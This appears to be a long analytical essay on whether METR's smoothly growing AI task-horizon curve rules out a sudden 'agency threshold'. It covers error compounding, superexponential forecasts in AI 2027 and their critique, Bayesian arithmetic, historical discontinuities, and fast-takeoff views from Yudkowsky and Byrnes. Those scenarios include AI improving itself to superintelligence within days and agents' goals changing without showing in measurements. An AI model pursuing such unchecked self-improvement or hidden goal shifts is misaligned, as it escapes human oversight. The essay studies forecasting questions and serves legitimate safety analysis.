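With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in front of them, or that models reason about each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the record. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that do not reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

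Reasoning also greatly increased how much models could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, when asked to answer directly, could not reliably add four numbers from the dictionary, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, could add more than 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The task tests one narrow skill, and Sinha and colleagues caution that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

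Self-conditioning matters when agents can recover from errors. In the simplest model it would make no difference, because the first error ends the task. If each error leads to m more on average, because the agent repeats its mistakes or its repairs introduce new ones, one error becomes 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), errors in total. This total grows without limit as m approaches 1, as in the series that a commenter used under Ruthenis's post.

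A training method that lowered m from about 1 to well below 1 could therefore cause a sudden gain on long tasks. Reasoning models may be an example. They arrived in late 2024, in the middle of the fastest growth on METR's chart, and o1 was much less prone than GPT-4 to repeating actions that had failed. But Sinha and colleagues did not test METR's tasks, and nobody has measured m for METR's agents, so a link between self-conditioning and the faster growth is only a guess.

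Self-conditioning would make the hazard rise during a task, which could explain the small shifts in Zhao's results. But Zhao's five strongest models in the original data are all capable of reasoning, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their results seem more likely to reflect differences between tasks, including skills that the agents lack.

### What this means for the argument from smoothness

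Compounding errors could explain the horizon curve without an agency threshold. If each model's hazard rate is roughly constant during a task, the 18,000-fold growth in the horizon between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 means that unrepaired errors per hour of human work fell by the same factor. A steady fall in that error rate would be enough to explain progress so far, although it leaves open why the fall was steady.

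But the same mechanism weakens the first step of the smooth-curve argument, that crossing a threshold would show up as a break in the curve. If r, the share of errors an agent corrects, suddenly rose from 50% to 75%, the horizon would only double. METR's estimates for strong models are uncertain by about a factor of two, so a change that users might well regard as a new ability to self-correct could be too small to detect.

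The same rise in r has a larger effect when r is already high. Raising r from 50% to 59% lengthens the horizon by about a fifth, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the horizon by ten, an increase that would take more than a year at METR's 131-day doubling time. Duan and colleagues measured r at between 33% and 66%, depending on the agent and the tasks. If those figures are typical, the smooth growth so far comes from a period when even a large improvement in self-correction had a modest effect on horizons. Someone who expects horizons to jump above the trend can reasonably argue that the jump would come later, as r approached 100%.

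However, that argument holds only if r rises for almost every kind of error. If an agent lacks the knowledge to recognise 10% of its errors, r cannot exceed 90%, and recovery can lengthen the horizon at most tenfold. Agents could acquire a general habit of checking their work all at once, but they would probably gain the knowledge needed to spot errors in chip design or tax law gradually. The hardest errors to notice would then limit the jump, and the horizon would grow only as fast as agents learned to catch them.

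## The argument that task horizons must eventually grow without limit

If agents learned to repair every kind of error, the formula for compounding errors would put no limit on their horizons. Some forecasters expect unlimited horizons for a more general reason, because they doubt that an agent able to do very long tasks would struggle with even longer ones.

A commenter, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised the idea under METR's March 2025 announcement of its results. He imagined agents that almost never fail at tasks that take people ten years. On an exponential trend, these agents would need four more doublings, and perhaps two more years, to manage tasks that take 160 years. The commenter found this hard to believe. He argued that agents should at some point become able to do tasks of any length as well as professionals can, so growth must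 become superexponential. For example, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before.

The comment also argued that if agents can do tasks only up to a certain length, they must lack some skill that longer tasks require. People have only a finite number of skills that agents lack, and most of these probably start to matter on fairly short tasks. Going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, for example, takes many more new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Agents that learn skills at a constant rate would therefore need less and less time for each doubling of their task horizon.

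For example, suppose agents lack 100 skills. Ten of them start to matter within the next doubling of task length, nine within the doubling after that, and 10% fewer with each further doubling. If agents learn 2.5 skills a month, the next doubling takes 4 months and the one after it 3.6 months. After 40 months they have learned all 100 skills, and no task is too long for them.

Other commenters questioned the constant rate. Skills needed only for long tasks may be harder to learn, because training data for them are scarcer and each example takes more computation. In the example above, if the average skill took 11% longer to learn with each doubling, this would cancel the 10% fall in the number of skills, and growth would stay exponential. Another objection was that agents can keep getting better at a skill well beyond human level, so they may never finish learning it.

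### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months

More generally, if the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the first n doublings take (T/α)(1 − (1 − α)^n) months. Solving for n gives the horizon after t months, starting from H₀:

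H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.1, k is about 6.6. The expression in brackets reaches zero when t = T/α, and the horizon is then infinite. The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, starting from a horizon of one hour:

| Time elapsed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 hours | 10 hours |
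| 24 months | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| 36 months | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |
| 40 months | 1,024 hours | No limit |

The superexponential curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but it has no sudden break along the way. Each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last, so the line on METR's logarithmic chart bends steadily upwards. After a year, the superexponential and exponential horizons differ by about 30%, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for any strong model.

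This weakens the inference that agents will stay limited because growth is smooth. Someone who trusts the exponential trend might think agents with 10-hour horizons are years away from doing year-long projects. On the superexponential curve, their horizons grow from 10 hours to no limit in 28 months without any sudden change. So smooth growth could count against an agency threshold and still be a poor guide to how capable agents will soon be.

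The skills argument also allows for a break in the trend. The commenter guessed that tasks longer than a few years require no additional skills. Horizons would then rise smoothly to a few years and jump once agents learned the last missing skill, much as in the jump-from-trend version of the threshold claim. METR's results could not have shown such a jump, since the longest tasks in its suite took people about 30 hours.

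### Whether an infinite horizon means anything

Whether horizons must become infinite depends on how we define them. Ngo's t-AGI scale compares AI with human experts, so t has no upper limit for a system that does everything at least as well as they do. METR's horizon instead depends on the agent's success rate. When another reader asked for the argument, the commenter accepted that horizons in METR's sense could grow smoothly for a billion years without ever becoming infinite.

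A reader illustrated the problem with chess programs, which we could measure by how long a grandmaster must think about each move to beat the best one. That time would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and then become infinite. A direct measure of playing strength would have shown no such spike. An infinite task horizon might likewise mean only that comparison with people is no longer a useful measure.

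A further difficulty is that METR times only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so by METR's rule the proof is a seven-year task, even though many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. Another reader argued that an agent with a 50% success rate on ten-year tasks of this kind would probably already be an AGI. If so, horizons would not have to grow without limit for agents to match people.

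The same reader pointed out that the argument gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. If AGI requires an infinite horizon and will arrive anyway, growth must speed up at some point. But anyone who had thought a finite horizon was enough would now have to add a milestone and expect AGI later. One of the METR paper's authors broadly agreed that growth should become superexponential. The paper mentions that AGI would have an infinite horizon but makes no forecast on that basis, because there was not enough data to tell whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% faster.

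### Comparing agents with people at each task length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from early 2026, tries to measure the human-relative horizon, which is the longest task at which an agent is still more reliable than the people METR timed. METR's data include those people's failures, so the post can use a success curve for them too. Their 50% horizon was 98 minutes, and their curve had a steepness of 0.38.

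If b and h are the agent's steepness and 50% horizon, and B and H are the human values, the two curves cross at a task length t*:

log₂ t* = (b log₂ h − B log₂ H) / (b − B)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, longer than the human horizon. But its curve was steeper and crossed the human curve at about 4.5 hours, so people did better on tasks longer than that. As an agent's steepness b falls towards the human value B, the crossing point goes to infinity. METR's 50% horizon would become infinite only if b fell to zero, which would mean that agents did as well on long tasks as on short ones.

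The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post also used a statistical test that penalises extra parameters to compare an exponential curve with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbola received 99% of the weight for human-relative horizons but only 45% for METR's. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the post, the result depends heavily on which models are included. If the hyperbola held, agents would overtake METR's human baseline at every task length in September 2026.

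METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out when the analysis was almost finished, seemed to confirm this. The model's steepness was 0.40, so close to the human value that the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The post cautions against taking this number literally. Small changes to the fit change it enormously. With the same 50% horizon but a steepness of 0.45, the formula above gives about 1,700 hours.

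A flatter curve is also an odd sign of progress, because a model can get one by doing worse on short tasks. Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on short tasks than some earlier models. If it had done better on them, its curve would probably have been steeper and its human-relative horizon much shorter. The post also used estimates from before March 2026, when METR made a correction that steepened the fitted curves.

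The human data are the weakest part of the comparison. METR has played down its human success rates because the people it hired had little incentive to finish long tasks. According to the curve fitted to their results, they would complete 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of one-month tasks, although METR timed nobody on anything that long. If better-motivated people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes instead of 845,000 years. The forecast date would move much less, to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people could complete 80% of those tasks. But these dates depend on the hyperbola, which there is little reason to trust when the human baseline is so uncertain.

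### How *AI 2027* used the assumption

The argument became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast published a few weeks after METR's announcement. It described month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were later. An accompanying model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Project) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

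One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. The forecasters put roughly 40% probability on exponential growth and 40% on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the two curves reach these targets after the following times:

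| Target 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's target is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes more than two years longer on the exponential curve, but only about eight months longer on the superexponential curve. On the superexponential curve, the forecast therefore depends little on how long a horizon a superhuman coder requires. The model then shortened all these times further, based on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research.

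### The dispute over the curve

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal objected that the forecasters had assumed the superexponential curve instead of finding it in the data. They had assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last without explaining why they chose that figure, and had treated it as certain, though it was one of the most important numbers in the model. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. When a Reddit user reran the model with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

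titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's results to show how little the data constrained the forecast. The curves fit almost equally well, but one, of the kind used in *AI 2027*, gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

One of the forecasters' reasons for superexponential growth was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But if earlier models waited longer for release, the progress from them to recent models took more time than the release dates suggest, so growth was slower. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.

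Another reason was that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. This roughly matches the 10% figure, since each range covers about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. But titotal doubted that the claim holds for language models, which learn from examples and have far more of them for short tasks. An amateur might do a one-week job by following tutorials, while a one-year job usually takes someone with years of experience.

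The forecasters thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the mistakes, and promised to fix most of them. They did not accept that the criticisms overturned their main conclusion. Lifland had put the probability of superexponential growth at 45%, before counting any speed-up from AI doing research, so he had never presented it as established. He also defended publishing a flawed model because it showed the reasoning behind the forecast and gave others something to improve. The forecasters conceded that something was probably wrong on the 15-nanosecond test. They would have considered rapid superexponential growth much less likely if horizons had started that low, but the model did not account for this.

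*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a forecast must match past data, and argues that titotal's standard is too strict in places. Titotal's central point still seems right for the argument from smoothness, because several growth curves fit METR's data. But the point applies equally to extending the exponential trend for another decade.

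### From task horizons to other measures

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a more detailed successor, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model relates horizons to effective compute rather than directly to calendar time. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. One parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter alone could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049.

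The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group was looking for alternatives to the horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people strongly disagree about whether growth will be superexponential. Lifland and his colleagues added two other ways to set the target, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers, and preferred the second.

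The latest forecasts depend even less on horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher was around 2030, and Kokotajlo's was around the end of 2028.

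They made the change mainly because METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. When they restricted the AI Futures Model to runs that matched this estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Adding an assumption about how small the speed-up had been in May made the forecast later. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods extended trends in research judgement, engineers' productivity and the share of research that AI automates, but not in task horizons.

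Someone's view of the new forecasts therefore need not depend on whether they accept the superexponential horizon curve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, so outsiders cannot check it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

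### The early curves and later measurements

The table compares the curves in *AI 2027* with METR's later measurements. Both curves start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on METR's larger suite and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the curves leave out the extra speed-up that the model predicted from AI research.

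| Model and measure | Exponential | Superexponential | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 4 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% horizon | 5.8 hours | 6.8 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 80% horizon | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 80% horizon | 86 minutes | 102 minutes | A little over an hour |

The 50% horizons were above both curves, while the 80% horizons, which *AI 2027* had forecast, were below both. The curves differ by less than 20% after nearly a year, so we cannot tell from these results which one is right. Impressions of the trend also changed quickly. When someone added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the *AI 2027* chart in late 2025, Kokotajlo noted a likely return to seven-month doublings, according to a comment under *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. A few months later, Opus 4.6 was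 well above that trend on the 50% measure.

By November 2026, the curves for the 50% horizon should have been easier to tell apart, with the exponential curve reaching about 25 hours and the superexponential one about 62. But METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues have since added may help, though only after METR has tested several generations of models on them.

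Broader comparisons suggest that *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July raised this to about 75%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares *AI 2027*'s curve with results from research work inside OpenAI, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. However, Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI was speeding up AI research in November by as much as *AI 2027* had projected for five months later.

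## How much a smooth trend lowers the probability of a threshold

Several growth curves fit METR's measurements, so a smooth record cannot prove that no agency threshold lies ahead. It can still make one less likely. How much less depends on how probable the record was if there is a threshold, compared with how probable it was if there is none. The odds of a threshold are the chance that one exists divided by the chance that none does, and Bayes' rule gives:

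odds after = odds before × P(smooth record | threshold) / P(smooth record | no threshold)

The curve could also have broken for reasons unrelated to agency, such as a fall in investment. But that risk lowers the probability of a smooth curve by about the same proportion whether or not there is a threshold, so it cancels out of the ratio below. Let f be the chance that a threshold, if there is one, lies at a task length that agents have already passed, and let d be the chance that passing it would have caused a visible break. The probability of a smooth curve if there is a threshold, divided by its probability if there isn't, is then 1 − fd.

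### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an agency threshold exists. They consider it equally likely to lie at any doubling of task length between one minute and ten years, and they are sure that crossing it would break the curve. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years is 1.2 million minutes, so the range covers about 20.2 doublings. Going from one minute to 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable estimates, covers 9.9 of them. So f is 0.49, d is 1, and:

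odds after = 1 × (1 − 0.49) = 0.51

probability after = 0.51 / 1.51 ≈ 34%

The same calculation gives these results for shorter and longer records:

| Smooth growth up to | Share of the range covered | Probability of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 29% | 41% |
| 16 hours | 49% | 34% |
| 1 month | 66% | 25% |
| 1 year | 84% | 14% |

Although the total probability of a threshold falls, the chance that it lies in the next doubling rises. At the start, each doubling had a 2.5% chance of containing the threshold. After smooth growth to 16 hours, the remaining 34% is spread over 10.3 doublings, or 3.3% each. With a doubling time of 131 days, the chance of crossing the threshold within a year rises from about 7% to about 9%. On these assumptions, the smooth record gives no reassurance to someone who worries mainly about the next year.

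The result also depends heavily on where the person expected the threshold to be. The table keeps the 50% prior and changes only the location:

| Where the threshold could lie | Share already passed | Probability after smooth growth to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Any doubling from 1 minute to 40 hours | 88% | 11% |
| Any doubling from 1 minute to 10 years | 49% | 34% |
| Anywhere above 1 month | 0% | 50% |
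| Any hour from 0 to 20,000 hours (10 years) | 0.1% | 50% |

If the threshold lies above one month, or 167 working hours, agents have not yet reached any task length where it could be, so the record does not change its probability. The last row shows that the choice of scale also matters. Spreading the probability evenly over hours instead of doublings puts almost all of it on tasks that take years.

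The other number, d, differs between the three versions of the threshold claim. It is close to 1 in the stall-then-jump version. In the jump-from-trend version, it depends on the size of the jump, and METR could easily miss one that only doubled the horizon. If d is 0.5, the probability falls from 50% to 43% instead of 34%. A smooth trend barely lowers the probability of the unseen-change version. If a change in agents' goals had a one in ten chance of showing up in their horizons, the probability would fall from 50% to 49%.

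### Reasons to expect no jump

The smooth record counts for more if there were already good reasons to doubt a jump. In *Takeoff speeds*, published a year before GPT-2 came out, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Someone should therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds a real one, and that slightly worse version would already transform the world.

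Applying this to task horizons is an inference. Agents that plan and correct themselves almost well enough should come before agents that do so well enough, and should already have long horizons. The argument lowers the prior probability of a threshold. Someone who starts at 20% instead of 50% ends at 11% after seeing smooth growth to 16 hours, if the illustration's other assumptions stay the same.

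One weak point in Christiano's argument is the assumption that a slightly worse ability gives slightly worse results. By the formula for compounding errors, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors has a tenth of the horizon of one that repairs 99%. The argument still works if agents take several years to get from 90% to 99%, but then it depends on how fast agents improve as well as on worse versions coming first.

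The history of technology offers a second reason. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected from the earlier trend, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year. If someone reaches 800 five years later, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if the new point is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

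| Type of discontinuity | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 |
| 100 years or more (large) | 15 |
| Large and robust | 12 |

Ten events caused all the large and robust discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. The 12 trends with such discontinuities are 32% of the total. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. On average, a trend had one large and robust discontinuity per thousand years.

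*A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its rough guess was that about four of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust, and that even four might be too many. Lowering the prior in the illustration from 50% to 32% gives a 19% probability of a threshold, and lowering it to 8% gives 4%.

The survey also somewhat supports the idea that smooth trends tend to stay smooth. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that all ten trends that looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential had discontinuities of some kind. The 20 trends that consistently looked like one or the other were about half as likely to have any. This evidence is partly circular, though, because a large jump makes it harder to describe a trend with a single shape.

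### How far the survey applies to task horizons

Only two of the trends concerned AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and errors in image recognition around the time of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. But at METR's long-run doubling time of 197 days, a ten-year discontinuity is more than 18 doublings, so the horizon would have to jump from 16 hours to tasks that take one person about 3,000 years.

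A sudden jump from 16 hours to two years of work would equal only about four years of progress at the old rate. Most people would call that dramatic, and it would be large enough to qualify as an agency threshold, but the survey would not count it. Grace mentions a point in the chess data that was four years ahead of the trend in 2008, and calls it eye-catching because the rest was so smooth. So jumps of the size that matters for task horizons could be considerably more common than the survey's figures suggest.

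A second difficulty is that the survey covers progress that was already under way. In a later review of arguments about AGI, AI Impacts says discontinuities in ongoing curves are quite rare, but points out that every measure that starts at zero must begin to rise at some point. Task horizons are an ongoing curve, but sustained goal pursuit, if someone could measure it directly, might stay at zero for years before rising. The rarity of jumps in ongoing curves would then be a poor guide to when or how quickly goal pursuit appeared.

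Sharp changes in the growth rate were also common. Grace counted roughly 15 of the 38 trends with at least one, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a discontinuity. So a low base rate for jumps doesn't give us reason to expect horizons to keep doubling at the same pace.

### Using the horizon trend as a limit

Recent writers have used METR's curve mostly to argue about dates, which is a different question from whether there will be a jump. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's 2025 paper offers little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Those forecasts could come true without a jump if growth were fast but smooth, and a jump could still come after they had failed.

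A closer match is extending the trend to estimate an upper bound on what agents will be able to do within a year. In January 2026, a METR staff member who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The forecast extended the trend from Claude Opus 4.5 and allowed for somewhat faster growth. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February.

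Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) raised its task-horizon guess to over 100 hours and gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. It no longer found any solid trend that could rule this out. The trend had not clearly broken, but it had stopped being a useful upper limit, because a modest speed-up from an already high level was enough to reach very long tasks.

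The same post gives a reason to think that very long tasks require few abilities that shorter tasks don't. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, since each step depends on the exact result of the last. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller milestones. If long projects are mostly made up of tasks that take a week or two, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size.

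A threshold would then probably lie below 80 hours. Agents with a 16-hour horizon have covered 81% of the doublings between one minute and 80 hours, so the probability of a threshold in the illustration is 16% instead of 34%. But the same argument implies that horizons will grow superexponentially once agents pass 80 hours, even without any new ability. The author doubts that the argument fully works, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

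### A small change in brains, a large change in abilities

The best-known argument for expecting a jump comes from human evolution. Humans are far more successful than other hominids in some ways, although little evolutionary time separates them. AI Impacts lists this among the reasons people give for expecting a jump with AGI, although jumps are usually rare. On this view, a smooth record of apes' abilities would not have led anyone to expect human abilities.

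A common reply is that evolution was not selecting apes for science or technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a large gain in those abilities. AI companies already select models for useful work, so they should have found such easy gains sooner. This reply is strongest for abilities that companies can test and train, and weaker for those that matter only over months or years, because a company cannot run many training episodes that long.

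Eliezer Yudkowsky is the writer most closely associated with sudden jumps. In the typical scenario, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months by repeatedly improving itself. If that process starts only when AI can do the work of AI researchers, the threshold could be at task lengths of weeks or months. This is the row of the table where the probability stays at 50%.

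In their discussion of *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about when AI would have a large impact as well as whether it would progress in jumps. Yudkowsky objected that views called "slow takeoff" usually imply a longer wait from 2021 until AI has a large impact. Rapid progress since then therefore doesn't settle which of them was right about jumps.

### Ships, aeroplanes and a new kind of AI

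Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed reason why the horizon curve might be irrelevant. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, especially the cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He thinks language models make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

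Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. He estimates that the transition would take 0 to 2 years and perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He expects this because the AI would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, without the many abilities that language models easily gain by imitating human text. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it well past that level took very little more.

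On Byrnes's account, the threshold belongs to a different technology from the language models that METR's curve tracks. A smooth curve for language models is about equally likely whether or not he is right, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

The survey contains a good precedent in the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, which rose gradually for decades as passenger ships improved. Aeroplanes were getting faster too, but they didn't affect the record because they couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had the range, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. The jump could not have been predicted from the steady improvement of ships, because it happened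 when aeroplanes passed the threshold in range that made their speed count.

Grace's account of intercontinental missiles suggests how people might see such a jump coming. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone who compared the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted that the record would jump once rockets had enough range. Similarly, we could track new kinds of AI separately instead of relying on a chart of the best systems overall. Byrnes would expect this to give little warning, because he thinks the new systems will do nothing impressive until very late.

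Byrnes accepts that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a large potential profit. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He associates Christiano with the argument that companies would use machines' advantages, such as speed and copying, before AI reached human level, and so smooth out the transition. Byrnes replies that progress can be smooth only if some obstacle is slow to remove, and he sees none that would hold the new AI back for long after it became useful.

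One possible obstacle is the specialised knowledge that agents need to notice their own mistakes. Byrnes thinks such an AI would acquire this knowledge by itself, as people do, only faster. If he is right, the obstacle would not last long, but his claim about learning speed is a prediction about a system nobody has built.

Others doubt that the new kind of AI would be so separate from the old. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader thought AGI would probably be a language model with some additions, and another pointed out that a new paradigm could build on language models even if they are not enough on their own. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. Its list of landmark discoveries includes neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. AGI could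 share all, most or only a few of these discoveries with current models.

METR's curve starts in 2019 and covers the last two discoveries on the list. Horizons stayed near the long-run trend after the first of these and grew faster after the second, without a single large leap that everyone recognises. The curve is therefore some evidence that changes of that size don't cause a large break. It provides no evidence about changes as deep as the transformer or deep learning, which came earlier, and Byrnes expects a change at least that deep.

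### Missing ideas that performance does not reveal

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar conclusion without committing to a particular kind of AI. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), he debates Abram Demski, who thinks superintelligence could come within a few years. Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind probably requires several algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an extremely rich search, and that we have little evidence that researchers have found most of them. Good performance on tasks doesn't show that researchers have found these ideas, because models may succeed in a different way.

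He calls one part of this argument the "missing update". When a language model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they thought. They should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they thought. Likewise, if agents complete 16-hour tasks, those tasks may never have required the kind of agency that people expected. Every point on the smooth trend would then fall below the threshold, however long the tasks were.

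A trend on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to progress on another. Second Thoughts describes a chart of older AI tests on which someone in 2013 could have extended the speech recognition trend by a couple of years, but could not have predicted that reading comprehension scores would take off after 2016. Horizons on software tasks might be just as uninformative about creative research.

Demski accepts part of this. He had also expected fluent conversation to come with more real understanding than it did. But he concludes that AI advances through many small improvements more often than through rare, deep insights. He argues that companies change their methods when the old ones stop working, and cites two substantial changes in training since 2022, which produced chatbots and reasoning models. He thinks models are already slightly creative and will become more so.

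Demski compares the dispute to two people watching water rise behind a dam. One is worried because the water is now several feet high, and the other replies that the dam is very tall. They also disagree about how to measure the water. Both have seen the same growth but have different priors about where the threshold lies, so more measurements below it won't make them agree.

### Moving the threshold

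One objection is that people who believe in a threshold can always move it. If agents progress smoothly past one-hour tasks, a believer can place the threshold at a day, then at a month or a year. A claim that fits every possible curve makes no testable prediction about the curve, so smooth growth can't count for or against it. Demski makes a related complaint when he says that one of Benson-Tilsen's replies feels like "god-of-the-gaps" reasoning, in which whatever AI has not yet done becomes the essential part of intelligence.

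Bayes' rule requires moving the expected location of the threshold outwards after smooth growth. In the illustration, the middle of the possible range starts at about 18 hours. Smooth growth to 16 hours rules out the shorter lengths, so the middle moves to about three and a half months, and the total probability of a threshold falls from 50% to 34%. Moving the threshold but keeping the probability at 50% is a mistake, because it ignores the probability originally given to the lengths that agents have passed. Someone who always placed the threshold above one month can keep the 50%, provided they said so in advance.

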